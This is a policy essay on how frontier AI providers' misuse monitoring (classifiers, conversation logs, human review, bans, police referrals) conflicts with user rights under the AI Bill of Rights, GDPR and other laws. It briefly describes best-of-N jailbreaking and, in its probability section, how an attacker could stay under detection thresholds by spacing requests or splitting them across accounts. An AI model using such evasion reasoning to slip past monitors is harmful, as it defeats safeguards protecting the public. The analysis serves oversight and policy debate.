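# User Rights and Safety Monitoring in Frontier AI: Where They Conflict and How Far They Can Be Reconciled

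## The rights users are promised and the safety measures they meet

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A provider is a company that runs such a model and answers requests to it, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some people use these models through their own accounts. Others use them through a business customer, an organisation that uses the model under contract and whose staff and clients are the individual users. In either case, the provider watches for misuse. It trains the model to refuse some requests, scans conversations for signs of harm, keeps records, has people read a few of them, closes accounts and occasionally contacts the police.

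Governments have drawn up rights for people affected by automated systems. The details differ from place to place, but they usually require companies to collect little data, explain their decisions and provide a human who can correct mistakes. These requirements are hard to reconcile with monitoring for misuse. To find the few users planning an attack, a provider has to examine the conversations of many who are not, and if it explains exactly how it identified someone, others learn how to avoid detection.

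### The rights

The best-known American list is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022 after a year of public consultation. Its five principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect a person's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The office wrote it before ChatGPT was released and mostly had hiring tools, benefits systems and policing software in mind. But the appendix also lists automated content moderation, which is similar to software that decides what a person may ask and whether an account stays open.

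Two of the principles concern the quality of the system. Under "safe and effective systems", the office asks developers to test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and guard against foreseeable misuse. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risk. Under the principle on algorithmic discrimination, systems should not disfavour people because of race, sex, religion, disability or another protected trait. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a general ban on such discrimination.

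The other three principles are the ones that safety monitoring most often runs into.

On data privacy, the office wants protections built in by default, so that "only data strictly necessary for the specific context is collected". Its technical companion, a longer guide to applying the principles, adds that organisations should set narrow goals for collection, set a timetable for deletion and record the reasons for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes the same idea binding. An organisation may collect only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation).

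Notice and explanation mean that people should know that an automated system is in use and understand "how and why it contributes to outcomes that impact you". The explanation should come with the decision or soon after. In Europe, the GDPR requires companies to tell people what they do with personal data. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they remove something or suspend an account. OpenAI's Irish company publishes reports under that Act on its content moderation, including its use of automated tools and human moderators.

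The last principle, the human alternative, is that people should have the option of a service without the automated system, or access to what the office calls "a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems you encounter". Under the technical companion, if that person overrules the system, the new decision has to take effect throughout it, and the organisation has to undo the consequences of the old one. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, it usually lets the person affected ask for a human review. Notice and human alternatives together come close to due process, which means notice of an adverse decision, the reasons for it, and a fair chance to contest it before someone able to change it.

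The Blueprint is a non-binding white paper. Its opening disclaimer states that it is not US government policy and creates no enforceable right. The White House officials who announced it, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, suggested that policymakers write its measures into law, which Congress has not done. President Trump revoked a separate Biden executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the Blueprint had no legal force to revoke. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's page for the Blueprint is now in the archived Biden White House website, under a banner that labels it historical material.

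Federal policy has since moved the other way. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks a "minimally burdensome" national framework and treats the variety of state AI laws as a cost to business. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) responded that the administration could adopt the AI Bill of Rights instead. American users can therefore use the Blueprint to judge what companies do, while European users can bring complaints to a regulator under rules with much of the same content.

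### One request through a provider's system

A careful parent and a poisoner might both ask a chatbot which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed.

The first safeguard is the model itself, which is trained to refuse some requests. A refusal is a decision by a model or a filter not to answer all or part of a request. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer neutral questions without the operational detail. The parent would probably get a list of products to keep apart, and the poisoner would get the same list but no help with quantities. To do this, the model needs no information about the person beyond the words of the conversation.

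Age is an exception. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) sets out a plan to predict whether each user is under 18 and give minors a more restricted version of the service, so what the model will discuss depends partly on a guess about the user's age. When the prediction is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor, and adults misclassified as minors have to verify their age to get the full version.

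Safety classifiers are models that run alongside the main model and score prompts or responses for signs of harmful use. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and runs several at once, each to detect a different kind of harm. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a high score can lead the system to add instructions that steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, to stop the answer. For images, the company also uses hash matching, which compares an upload's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse material. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes checks on prompts, responses and uploads. Content flagged by these checks usually leads to a warning or a blocked reply.

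A classifier can judge a message from its text alone, but providers sometimes also take the user's history into account. Anthropic explains in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and relax them after a quiet period. This requires a record of each user's past flags. Anthropic also admits that the filters produce false positives, meaning harmless conversations or users flagged as harmful. A nurse or a crime novelist who has been wrongly flagged several times may therefore face a stricter filter, which is more likely to flag their next harmless question too. Such errors can also fall on one group. In an example from the Blueprint, a social media platform's automated moderation silenced Black users who had quoted racist messages to criticise them.

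The provider normally records the exchange in an abuse monitoring log, whether or not the model answered. The log holds prompts, responses and classifier scores, which the provider uses to detect and investigate misuse. OpenAI's *Your data*, which covers the interface that business customers' software uses, gives a default retention period of 30 days. Some of these customers negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses after answering. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material, and it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model to investigate severe risks. Anthropic has gone further with its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* lists those for which retention is the rule, including Claude Fable 5.2, though eligible customers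 can have ZDR on some of them for a limited time. A customer-managed key, an encryption key that the customer holds, is a partial substitute for ZDR because nobody can read the stored content without it.

A log is of little use unless its entries can be traced to someone. An individual subscriber's requests can be traced to an account, but for a business customer, the provider may know only which organisation sent the request. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets customers decide whether to pass along user IDs, and advises scrambling them cryptographically first. If the provider cannot tell one user of a hospital's software from another, it knows less about each of them, but its response to one person's misuse may affect the whole hospital.

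Some time after answering a request, the provider may analyse it together with others. Forty questions about cleaners that edge towards a recipe reveal much more than one such question does. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. It adds that espionage and data extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same case, and mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

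One method is hierarchical summarisation, in which software condenses each interaction into a short summary, then examines an account's summaries together for signs of trouble. Anthropic applied it to the feature that lets Claude operate a computer, and used the results to select users for people to investigate. The provider has to know which requests came from the same account, and sometimes which accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic and OpenAI agree that this kind of analysis is necessary, but have differed over whether the provider must hold the content to do it. OpenAI argued in August 2026 that retention requirements for frontier models conflict with many customers' security obligations. OpenAI was previewing a competing product at the time, but Anthropic has also begun to offer customers the option of keeping the monitoring data in storage they control.

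In human review, an employee or contractor reads a flagged conversation, which exposes more to another person than any other step. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. That reason is sensible, but it means a reviewer who opens the question about cleaners may also read what the person wrote that evening about a divorce. Anthropic describes tighter limits for the data it retains from business customers using its most capable models. No employee can read conversations by default, only a small approved group can review flagged ones, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each access. Both accounts come from the companies themselves.

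The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on or act on it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the possible actions, from a warning to the loss of the account, and names the severity of the violation and the user's record as factors in the choice. After a serious ban, OpenAI also aims to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, so it needs some way to recognise a person who does not want to be recognised. The company says only that it "may" notify the user with reasons and "may" reassess the decision on appeal. In its statement on community safety a week earlier, it had written more firmly that it reviews appeals, but it did not specify how quickly or whether a person does the reviewing.

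A small number of requests are passed outside the company. OpenAI tells the police when a user's conversations suggest a credible threat to other people that could soon be carried out. It applies this test flexibly, since a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. A referral is useful to the police only if it helps them find someone, so the provider needs a name, a location or a payment record. US law separately requires providers to report child abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Some data also leave the company at governments' request. In the same six months, OpenAI received 146 government requests for content, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests.

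### The conflict inside the Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for both user rights and monitoring. Its principle on safe and effective systems calls for ongoing monitoring throughout a system's life, with people checking the automated monitors, and its guidance counts deliberate misuse among the risks that developers should identify. The principle calls for monitoring the system's performance, not the user, but that distinction is hard to maintain with a chatbot, whose performance consists of replies to people. Anyone checking whether a chatbot is helping poisoners has to look at what users asked and what the model answered.

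The privacy principle promises freedom from "unchecked surveillance". The office defines surveillance technology to include products that can monitor or retain communications concerning individuals, when those products are paired with automated analysis and the outcome could affect someone's rights or access. On a plain reading, this includes a classifier connected to a log. The office would allow such surveillance only where it is strictly necessary for a legitimate purpose and proportionate to the need. This is close to the legal test of proportionality, under which an interference with a right must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for it, and do no more harm than good. The office also wanted surveillance to use the least invasive means and cover as few people as possible, and it opposed continuous monitoring in workplaces, including digital ones. A provider that scans every prompt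 from a company's employees would struggle to meet these conditions.

A defender of the scanning could answer that the promise is about surveillance without checks, and that access limits and outside oversight provide those checks. The office allowed for this argument by accepting that exceptions might be necessary to balance competing public interests, but it did not say how to balance them.

It also softened the right to notice by accepting that police work may call for adjusted notice, or none, to protect sources and methods. That allowance concerns law enforcement, and a private company cannot simply use it to justify not telling a user about a ban. A less prominent passage on explanations fits a provider better. It lets organisations simplify an explanation to account for fraud or other risks of revealing how they reach decisions, provided that the simplification is scientifically supportable.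 A provider could rely on this passage to withhold the exact phrase that triggered a classifier, but it would be a weak justification for giving no reason at all.

Each measure on the request's path puts its main strain on a different part of these promises:

| Safety measure | Right under most strain | Source of the strain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Explanation | A full reason can show how to get round the rule |
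| Safety classifier | Freedom from unchecked surveillance | It reads everyone's messages to find a few |
| Abuse monitoring log | Data minimisation and storage limitation | The provider keeps content in case it matters later |
| Analysis across conversations | Limits on monitoring and on reuse of data | It links separate requests into a picture of one user |
| Human review | Privacy of the conversation | A stranger reads the flagged exchange and its context |
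| Warning or ban | Due process and the human alternative | Reasons and a second look are at the provider's discretion |
| Referral to police | Notice | Telling the user first could defeat the purpose |

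## How the law weighs a safety purpose against a user's rights

The White House office accepted that privacy must sometimes give way to other public interests, but it offered no method for deciding when. The GDPR provides one, and it applies to any provider that offers a chatbot to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The provider must have a good reason for monitoring and meet several other requirements as well.

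### What the GDPR asks of a provider

Article 5 of the GDPR sets the principles for every use of personal data. A controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must state a specific purpose. That purpose limits how much data it may hold (data minimisation) and for how long (storage limitation). Article 5 doesn't set a retention period in days, but it puts the burden of proof on the controller, so a provider that keeps chats for 30 days must be able to explain why a week would not be enough. The provider will struggle to do so if its stated purpose is as broad as "safety", since almost any conversation might one day be useful for that.

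Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for processing personal data and lists six. Consent is a poor fit for misuse monitoring because an attacker would refuse it. A legal duty to keep the data would be a stronger basis, but no EU law expressly requires providers to keep chats. That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), which JD Supra's *GDPR* (2024) describes as by far the most popular basis. The main official guidance on it is *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, issued for public comment. The Board's guidelines are not binding, but companies and regulators widely follow them.

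A controller must meet all three conditions of the test. First, it must be pursuing a legitimate interest. A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest* (2024) explains that the interest must be lawful, precisely stated and present, which excludes a purely hypothetical future need. The interest does not have to appear in a statute, as the EU's Court of Justice had confirmed a few days earlier in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors.

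The harder question is whose interest the safety purpose serves. A commercial company may claim only economic and commercial interests as its own, according to EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog. The Court of Justice took the same view in 2023 in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, holding that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest of its own in collecting data to help the police detect crimes. Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interests* points to another option, since Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties. These must be specific third parties, not the public at large, and EU Law Analysis adds that a company relying on someone else's interest will generally find the other two conditions harder to meet.

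The second condition is necessity, which means the company must use a less intrusive method if one would achieve its aim about as well. Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* reports that the authorities want companies to judge necessity against data minimisation and to read the whole provision narrowly.

If the first two conditions are met, the controller moves to the third, the balancing itself. It compares its interest with the interests and fundamental rights of the people whose data it uses, and it may not go ahead if theirs weigh more. The result depends on how sensitive the data is, how many people are affected, what could happen to them and whether they would reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Children's interests carry extra weight. Safeguards such as early deletion can tip the balance in the controller's favour. The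 guidelines also warn controllers not to choose this basis automatically or, as William Fry's *Striking the Right Balance* puts it, to use it to "circumvent specific legal requirements".

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and a few similar matters unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that a person has plainly made public, and substantial public interest, but the last of these needs an EU or national law behind it, so a company cannot simply decide that its own monitoring qualifies.

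Users also keep some control after the company has collected their data. Under Article 21, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interests "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company must then stop, unless it needs the data for a legal claim or demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If it has no overriding grounds, Article 17 lets the person demand erasure. Article 17 has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims, among others, but no general one for safety or security. Under Article 23, only EU or national legislation can restrict these rights to protect public security or prevent crime.

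### A 30-day log as an example

Suppose a provider keeps every consumer chat for 30 days, searches the log for attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks, and then deletes everything it has not flagged. (With business customers the analysis is messier, because the customer usually decides what happens to the data and the provider may be acting only on its instructions.)

"Detecting attempts to obtain help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks" is a specific enough purpose, because a regulator can tell from it what the provider is and is not looking for.

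The provider would probably also pass the first part of the legitimate-interests test if it cited its own interest in keeping criminals off its product, because they expose it to lawsuits, damage its reputation and drive away customers. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, name fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and policing one's own service for cyber misuse is similar to both. Such policing differs from Meta's attempt to justify data collection by reference to crime in general. The provider should not claim to be protecting the world from bioterrorism, because that is a public interest and a pathogen's possible victims are everyone, not a specific third party. A hospital under attack by hackers is specific, but the provider does not know which hospital when it starts collecting chats.

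Providers can point to espionage and extortion campaigns already found on their services as evidence that the interest is present. For weapons, they would have to rely more on what their models could do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets frontier AI laws, defines three tiers of chemical and biological risk. At the second tier, a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A regulator would probably accept that a provider need not wait for a first attack, though it might ask for evidence that the model in use is near that level.

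The most serious arguments concern necessity. The provider has to justify storing the content of chats, doing so for every user, and keeping it for 30 days. An obvious alternative is to run a classifier on each message as it arrives and store only the conversations it flags, perhaps with only the scores for the rest. The provider could answer that a classifier may not recognise every attack. If investigators discover a new attack technique on day 20, they can look for earlier uses of it only if the earlier chats still exist. The same problem arises with attacks spread over hundreds of requests that each look harmless.

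This is a good argument for keeping some content for some time, but a weaker one for keeping it for 30 days. To defend that period, the provider would need records showing how often its investigators relied on chats more than two weeks old. If nearly all investigations used only material less than ten days old, storage limitation would require a shorter period. The provider's other practices could also count against it. OpenAI offers zero data retention to some business customers, so it evidently thinks it can manage the risk in those cases without a full log. It could reply that it knows who those customers are and has a contract with them, whereas anyone can open a consumer account. That may well be right, but OpenAI would still have to consider whether some consumers could have shorter retention too.

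The balancing could go either way and depends largely on the safeguards. The provider can point to the severity of the harm, the short time it keeps the log, and the likelihood that no person will ever read a given chat. But nearly all of the people in the log have done nothing wrong and have told the chatbot things they might not tell a friend, and some of them are children. A regulator could reasonably accept the log if only a few investigators can open it and every search is recorded. A provider that also used the log to train models or target advertising would need a justification other than safety for doing so.

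The provider's case is weakest under Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans the processing of sensitive data unless an exception applies. Any large log of consumer chats contains such data, including diagnoses, prayers, sexual histories and political opinions. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, one such item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban. None of the exceptions fits well. Explicit consent must be freely given, so the provider would need to offer the service to users who refuse logging, including those planning to cause harm. The exception for substantial public interest would require a law that authorises the log.

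The provider's best argument is that it does not look for health data and receives it only because users type it in. It could cite *GC and Others v CNIL*, a 2019 judgment on search engines. The Court of Justice applied the ban only within the limits of the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant when someone asked it to remove a link. The comparison helps the provider, but perhaps not enough, because a search engine indexes pages that others have published, while a chatbot provider stores what its own users confide to it and could design its system differently.

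The rights to object and to request erasure add little protection for a 30-day log, because the GDPR gives a company a month to answer a request, and by then the provider would have deleted most of the log. They matter more for flagged conversations that the provider keeps longer. A journalist who asks about chemical weapons for work, for example, could object based on her particular situation, and the provider would have to explain why its interest in her conversation is compelling. An attacker can object as easily as a journalist, so the provider would be tempted to give everyone the same answer, but Article 21 requires an answer about the individual.

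So the provider could probably justify keeping a log, would find it harder to justify keeping it for 30 days, and might be unable to justify processing sensitive data. This is a strange result, because the sensitive data that is hardest to justify has nothing to do with weapons.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen several of these rules in a package known as the digital omnibus. One part amended the AI Act and is now law. The other, which would amend the GDPR, was still in negotiation in late 2026.

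Two provisions in the Commission's GDPR proposal were directly relevant to chat logs. As ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains, a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, and a change to Article 9 would add an exception to the ban on using sensitive data. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual.

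Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, explicitly opposed Article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October they had changed their minds. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October, and two days later the privacy campaign group noyb attacked it in *AI* (2026). According to noyb, the position brought the article back as Article 88bis, and the law would presume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it processes personal data "in the context of AI". The group acknowledged that the Council had added references to the right to object and to the duty to take protective measures, but pointed out that both would apply in any case.

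Other descriptions are milder. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, mentions "clarifications on the lawful ground" and appropriate safeguards in connection with training data. The difference matters for safety monitoring because a provider that searches old chats for attackers is operating an AI service and need not be training anything. A provision about training would barely affect the 30-day log, whereas one about anything "in the context of AI" would make the balancing much easier for the provider. Even then, the provider would have only its legal basis, and would still have to justify the 30 days under the separate requirements of data minimisation and storage limitation.

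The exception for sensitive data could help providers more. In a note, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed limiting it to "incidental and residual processing" during the development and operation of AI. Health data in a misuse log are incidental, because nobody goes looking for them. They are harder to call residual when a provider stores every chat in full, because the word suggests traces left after a company has tried to filter out the rest.

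White reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, as the data protection authorities had urged, and added standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). A provider would therefore still be subject to the GDPR if it scrambled the user IDs in its log but kept the means to unscramble them. None of this is final, because negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when the Council announced its position.

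The AI Act amendments went through much faster. They entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They mainly delay existing obligations. Companies whose stand-alone AI systems count as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027 to meet most of their obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists other changes, including new prohibited uses, a wider legal basis for processing data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers of frontier models got no similar delay. Their duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026,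 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Duties to monitor

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out those duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider's main duties are to test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists similar duties and adds that the provider must notify the Commission.

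Article 55 therefore requires providers to monitor models, but it does not expressly require them to monitor users. However, the risks that a provider must assess include those that stem from a model's use, which would be difficult to assess without any knowledge of what people do with the model.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers may follow to show that they comply with the Act, is more detailed. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance in some other way. Under Measure 3.5 of the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree to carry out "appropriate post-market monitoring", which means gathering information about a model's abilities, tendencies and effects after release. Signatories that run their own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model there as well. The measure gives eleven example methods, which signatories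 must take into account but need not all adopt. Most involve no surveillance of users. These include feedback forms, payments to people who report flaws, work with academics, and searches of public forums and known malware.

Two of these methods come closer to examining chat logs: gathering information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, and "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of the model's inputs and outputs. Measure 5.1 of the Code separately requires adequate safety mitigations. Its examples include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but a signatory could choose a different combination. The Code thus requires signatories to monitor the model and permits them to monitor users for that purpose. Its reference to privacy-preserving methods shows that the drafters saw the conflict with users'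 privacy.

At OpenAI, a legal duty to control a model's risks has become a reason to monitor users. The company wrote its framework partly to satisfy the Code, and the framework lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations as tools for monitoring after launch. For the risk that people will use AI to manipulate public opinion, OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand. That is sensible, since a propaganda campaign depends less on what a model can do than on who is using it and how often.

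Under the GDPR test, a provider cannot easily claim that the AI Act obliges it to keep chats, because the Act leaves the method to the provider. It can argue that the Act obliges it to reduce the risk of misuse, and that this gives its interest in monitoring more weight. It would still have to show that the monitoring is necessary, and a regulator could point to the Code's list of less intrusive methods.

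California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, is largely about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law requires developers to assess their models, but it does not require them to monitor users or search conversations for incidents to report.

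The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments concern the companies' own organisation and do not require them to monitor users or particular models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. If the standards cover misuse detection, they could in effect create a monitoring duty, and it would then matter a good deal whether they also limit what data the companies may keep.

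In early December 2026, Congress was considering three larger proposals, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Despite its name, the MONITOR Act is about models, and it would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

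These central provisions do not regulate what data a provider may collect from users, how long the provider may keep it or who may read it. The SAFE AI Act could still affect user privacy, because evaluators working inside a company may need to see how people use a model, and that information is in the company's logs. A limit on the evaluators' access to conversations would be easy to add while the Act is a discussion draft. The liability provision could affect privacy less directly, since a developer that may have to defend itself in court has a reason to keep more records.

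The United States has no federal privacy law, so California's rules are the nearest American equivalent to the GDPR, and they give companies more room to use data for security. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, people can ask a company to delete their data, but the company may refuse if it needs the data to "help to ensure security and integrity", which covers resisting fraud and other illegal acts, and protecting people's physical safety. The use must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate. In California, the provider with the 30-day log would therefore have a specific exception that the GDPR lacks.

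The state's privacy agency has added rules on automated decision-making, which companies must follow from January 2027. When software replaces human judgement in a significant decision about someone's credit, housing, education, work or healthcare, the company must notify the person, explain the decision if asked and often let them opt out. The company may leave out of the notice and explanation anything that would compromise its ability to detect security incidents, resist illegal acts or keep people physically safe. It can also refuse the opt-out if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Closing a chatbot account is probably not a significant decision under these rules, so a banned user would gain little from them.

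### The argument from bank records

Laws on frontier AI mostly do not require providers to monitor their users, but older laws require such monitoring in other industries. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, de Mello Barreto (2025) argues that these older laws show how monitoring can help prevent crime while respecting privacy.

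De Mello Barreto's first model is the reporting of child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they find it, but does not require them to look for it. American courts have relied on this difference in upholding the law. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar rule for AI would create a central record of dangerous incidents without ordering any company to read its users' chats. De Mello Barreto's example is a vetoed California bill that would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. SB 53 has since introduced a version of the idea.

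He also sees a flaw in requiring companies to report only what they find, because they may then prefer not to look. A company could even build a product that it cannot monitor, for instance by running the model on the user's own device. Meta reports abuse material that it finds on public Facebook feeds, but it cannot search encrypted WhatsApp messages.

De Mello Barreto's second model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers and their transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974. It noted that the government could not see the records without legal process, that the rules covered particular kinds of transactions, and that the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. He suggests that an AI law could similarly require providers to keep records of specific high-risk patterns and require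 the police to have legal authority to obtain them.

The comparison with banks is a strong reply to the claim that a free society cannot require private companies to keep records, because American banks have had to do so for half a century. But the ruling that the Bank Secrecy Act is constitutional does not show that the Act prevents much crime, or that its benefits justify the loss of privacy. Banks also have an easier task than AI companies. Their reporting rule for cash starts at $10,000, and a machine can apply it perfectly. Online services can likewise recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a conversation about viruses is dangerous, since the user might be a terrorist, a worried parent or a student preparing for an exam.

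De Mello Barreto himself raises the strongest reply, which is that chats can expose "intimate thoughts and personal relationships" that bank records generally do not. A bank statement might show that a woman paid a clinic $200, while her conversation with a chatbot could include her symptoms, what she fears they mean, and why she has not told her husband. It may also include things she considered but never did, which would leave no bank record. He thinks courts might therefore demand stronger safeguards for AI records than they did for bank records, and that blanket monitoring could be constitutionally suspect.

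He proposes substantial safeguards. Automated systems would scan only for indicators of catastrophic misuse that the law had defined in advance. The law could bar companies from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk and require them to delete data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of another crime. Independent boards would watch for gradual expansion of the system, and people could sue over misuse of their data.

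These conditions would rule out much of what providers now do voluntarily. Anthropic's classifiers look for many kinds of harm, and OpenAI tells the police about threats of violence that would hurt one person. Both practices may be justified, but neither fits a scheme confined to catastrophe. The bank analogy also gives little support to the 30-day log of every chat, since de Mello Barreto would have providers keep records of specific high-risk patterns. It supports keeping conversations flagged by a scan, along with enough of the surrounding record to investigate them. The provider would still need its own evidence to justify keeping other users' conversations.

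## Keeping conversation logs and the duty to keep little data

Providers keep ordinary users' conversations mainly because a single exchange rarely shows whether someone is an attacker. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Plenty of IT staff ask both questions for ordinary reasons.

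If that is right, a provider that deletes everything immediately will miss some attacks. The important questions for data minimisation are how many attacks it would miss and how much of the log it would need to keep to catch them.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and that attackers produce suspicious-looking exchanges three times as often as other people do. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each suspicious exchange then multiplies the odds that the account is malicious by three:

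odds after *n* suspicious exchanges = 3ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000

One suspicious exchange leaves the odds at 3 in a million. A provider that closed accounts on that evidence would be wrong more than 300,000 times for each time it was right. Ten independent suspicious exchanges multiply the odds by 59,049, which raises the probability to about 6%. Fifteen multiply them by more than 14 million, which raises it to about 93%.

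These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why providers want a history and how it can also protect innocent users. A provider that has only one exchange must either ignore it or wrongly accuse many people.

The same arithmetic shows how an attacker could stay hidden. Someone who sends one suspicious request every three days sends only ten in a 30-day window, so the probability never exceeds 6%. Someone who divides fifteen requests equally among three accounts looks even less suspicious, with a probability of only about 1 in 4,000 for each account. A longer log would help catch the first attacker, and linking accounts would help catch the second. Both measures would also expose everyone else to more monitoring, and the formula sets no limit on this because more data always improves its result.

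The calculation also assumes that the exchanges are independent, meaning that once we know whether a user is an attacker, one suspicious exchange does not change the probability of another. Real users' exchanges are not independent, because a person who asks one question about malicious software often asks twenty as part of their job.

Suppose that 100 accounts in every million belong to security testers, whose exchanges look suspicious as often as an attacker's do. Fifteen suspicious exchanges would rule out nearly everyone else but still leave 100 testers for every attacker. The probability that the account is malicious would then be about 1% instead of 93%, and more exchanges of the same kind would not raise it. A classifier can also repeat a mistake. If it misreads a phrase in a nurse's standard template, fifteen flags can all come from that one error, so they are not independent evidence.

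The number of harmless exchanges around the suspicious ones also matters. Suppose 3% of an attacker's exchanges look suspicious, compared with 1% of other people's. A user with 1,000 exchanges, fifteen of them suspicious, is then less likely to be an attacker than the average account holder, because an attacker would have produced about thirty suspicious exchanges and anyone else about ten. A system that counts only suspicious exchanges would wrongly rate this user as more likely than average to be an attacker.

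Dependence can also help the provider. Two questions that are harmless separately may together form a recognisable plan, as in Houze's example, and the pair may be much stronger evidence than the formula implies.

A provider needs only a score and an account number for each exchange to do the multiplication, so it could delete the text immediately. It does need the text to tell a tester from an attacker, to recognise combinations of requests, and to recheck old exchanges after it improves its classifier. The argument for keeping text therefore depends on how often the provider needs to do these things.

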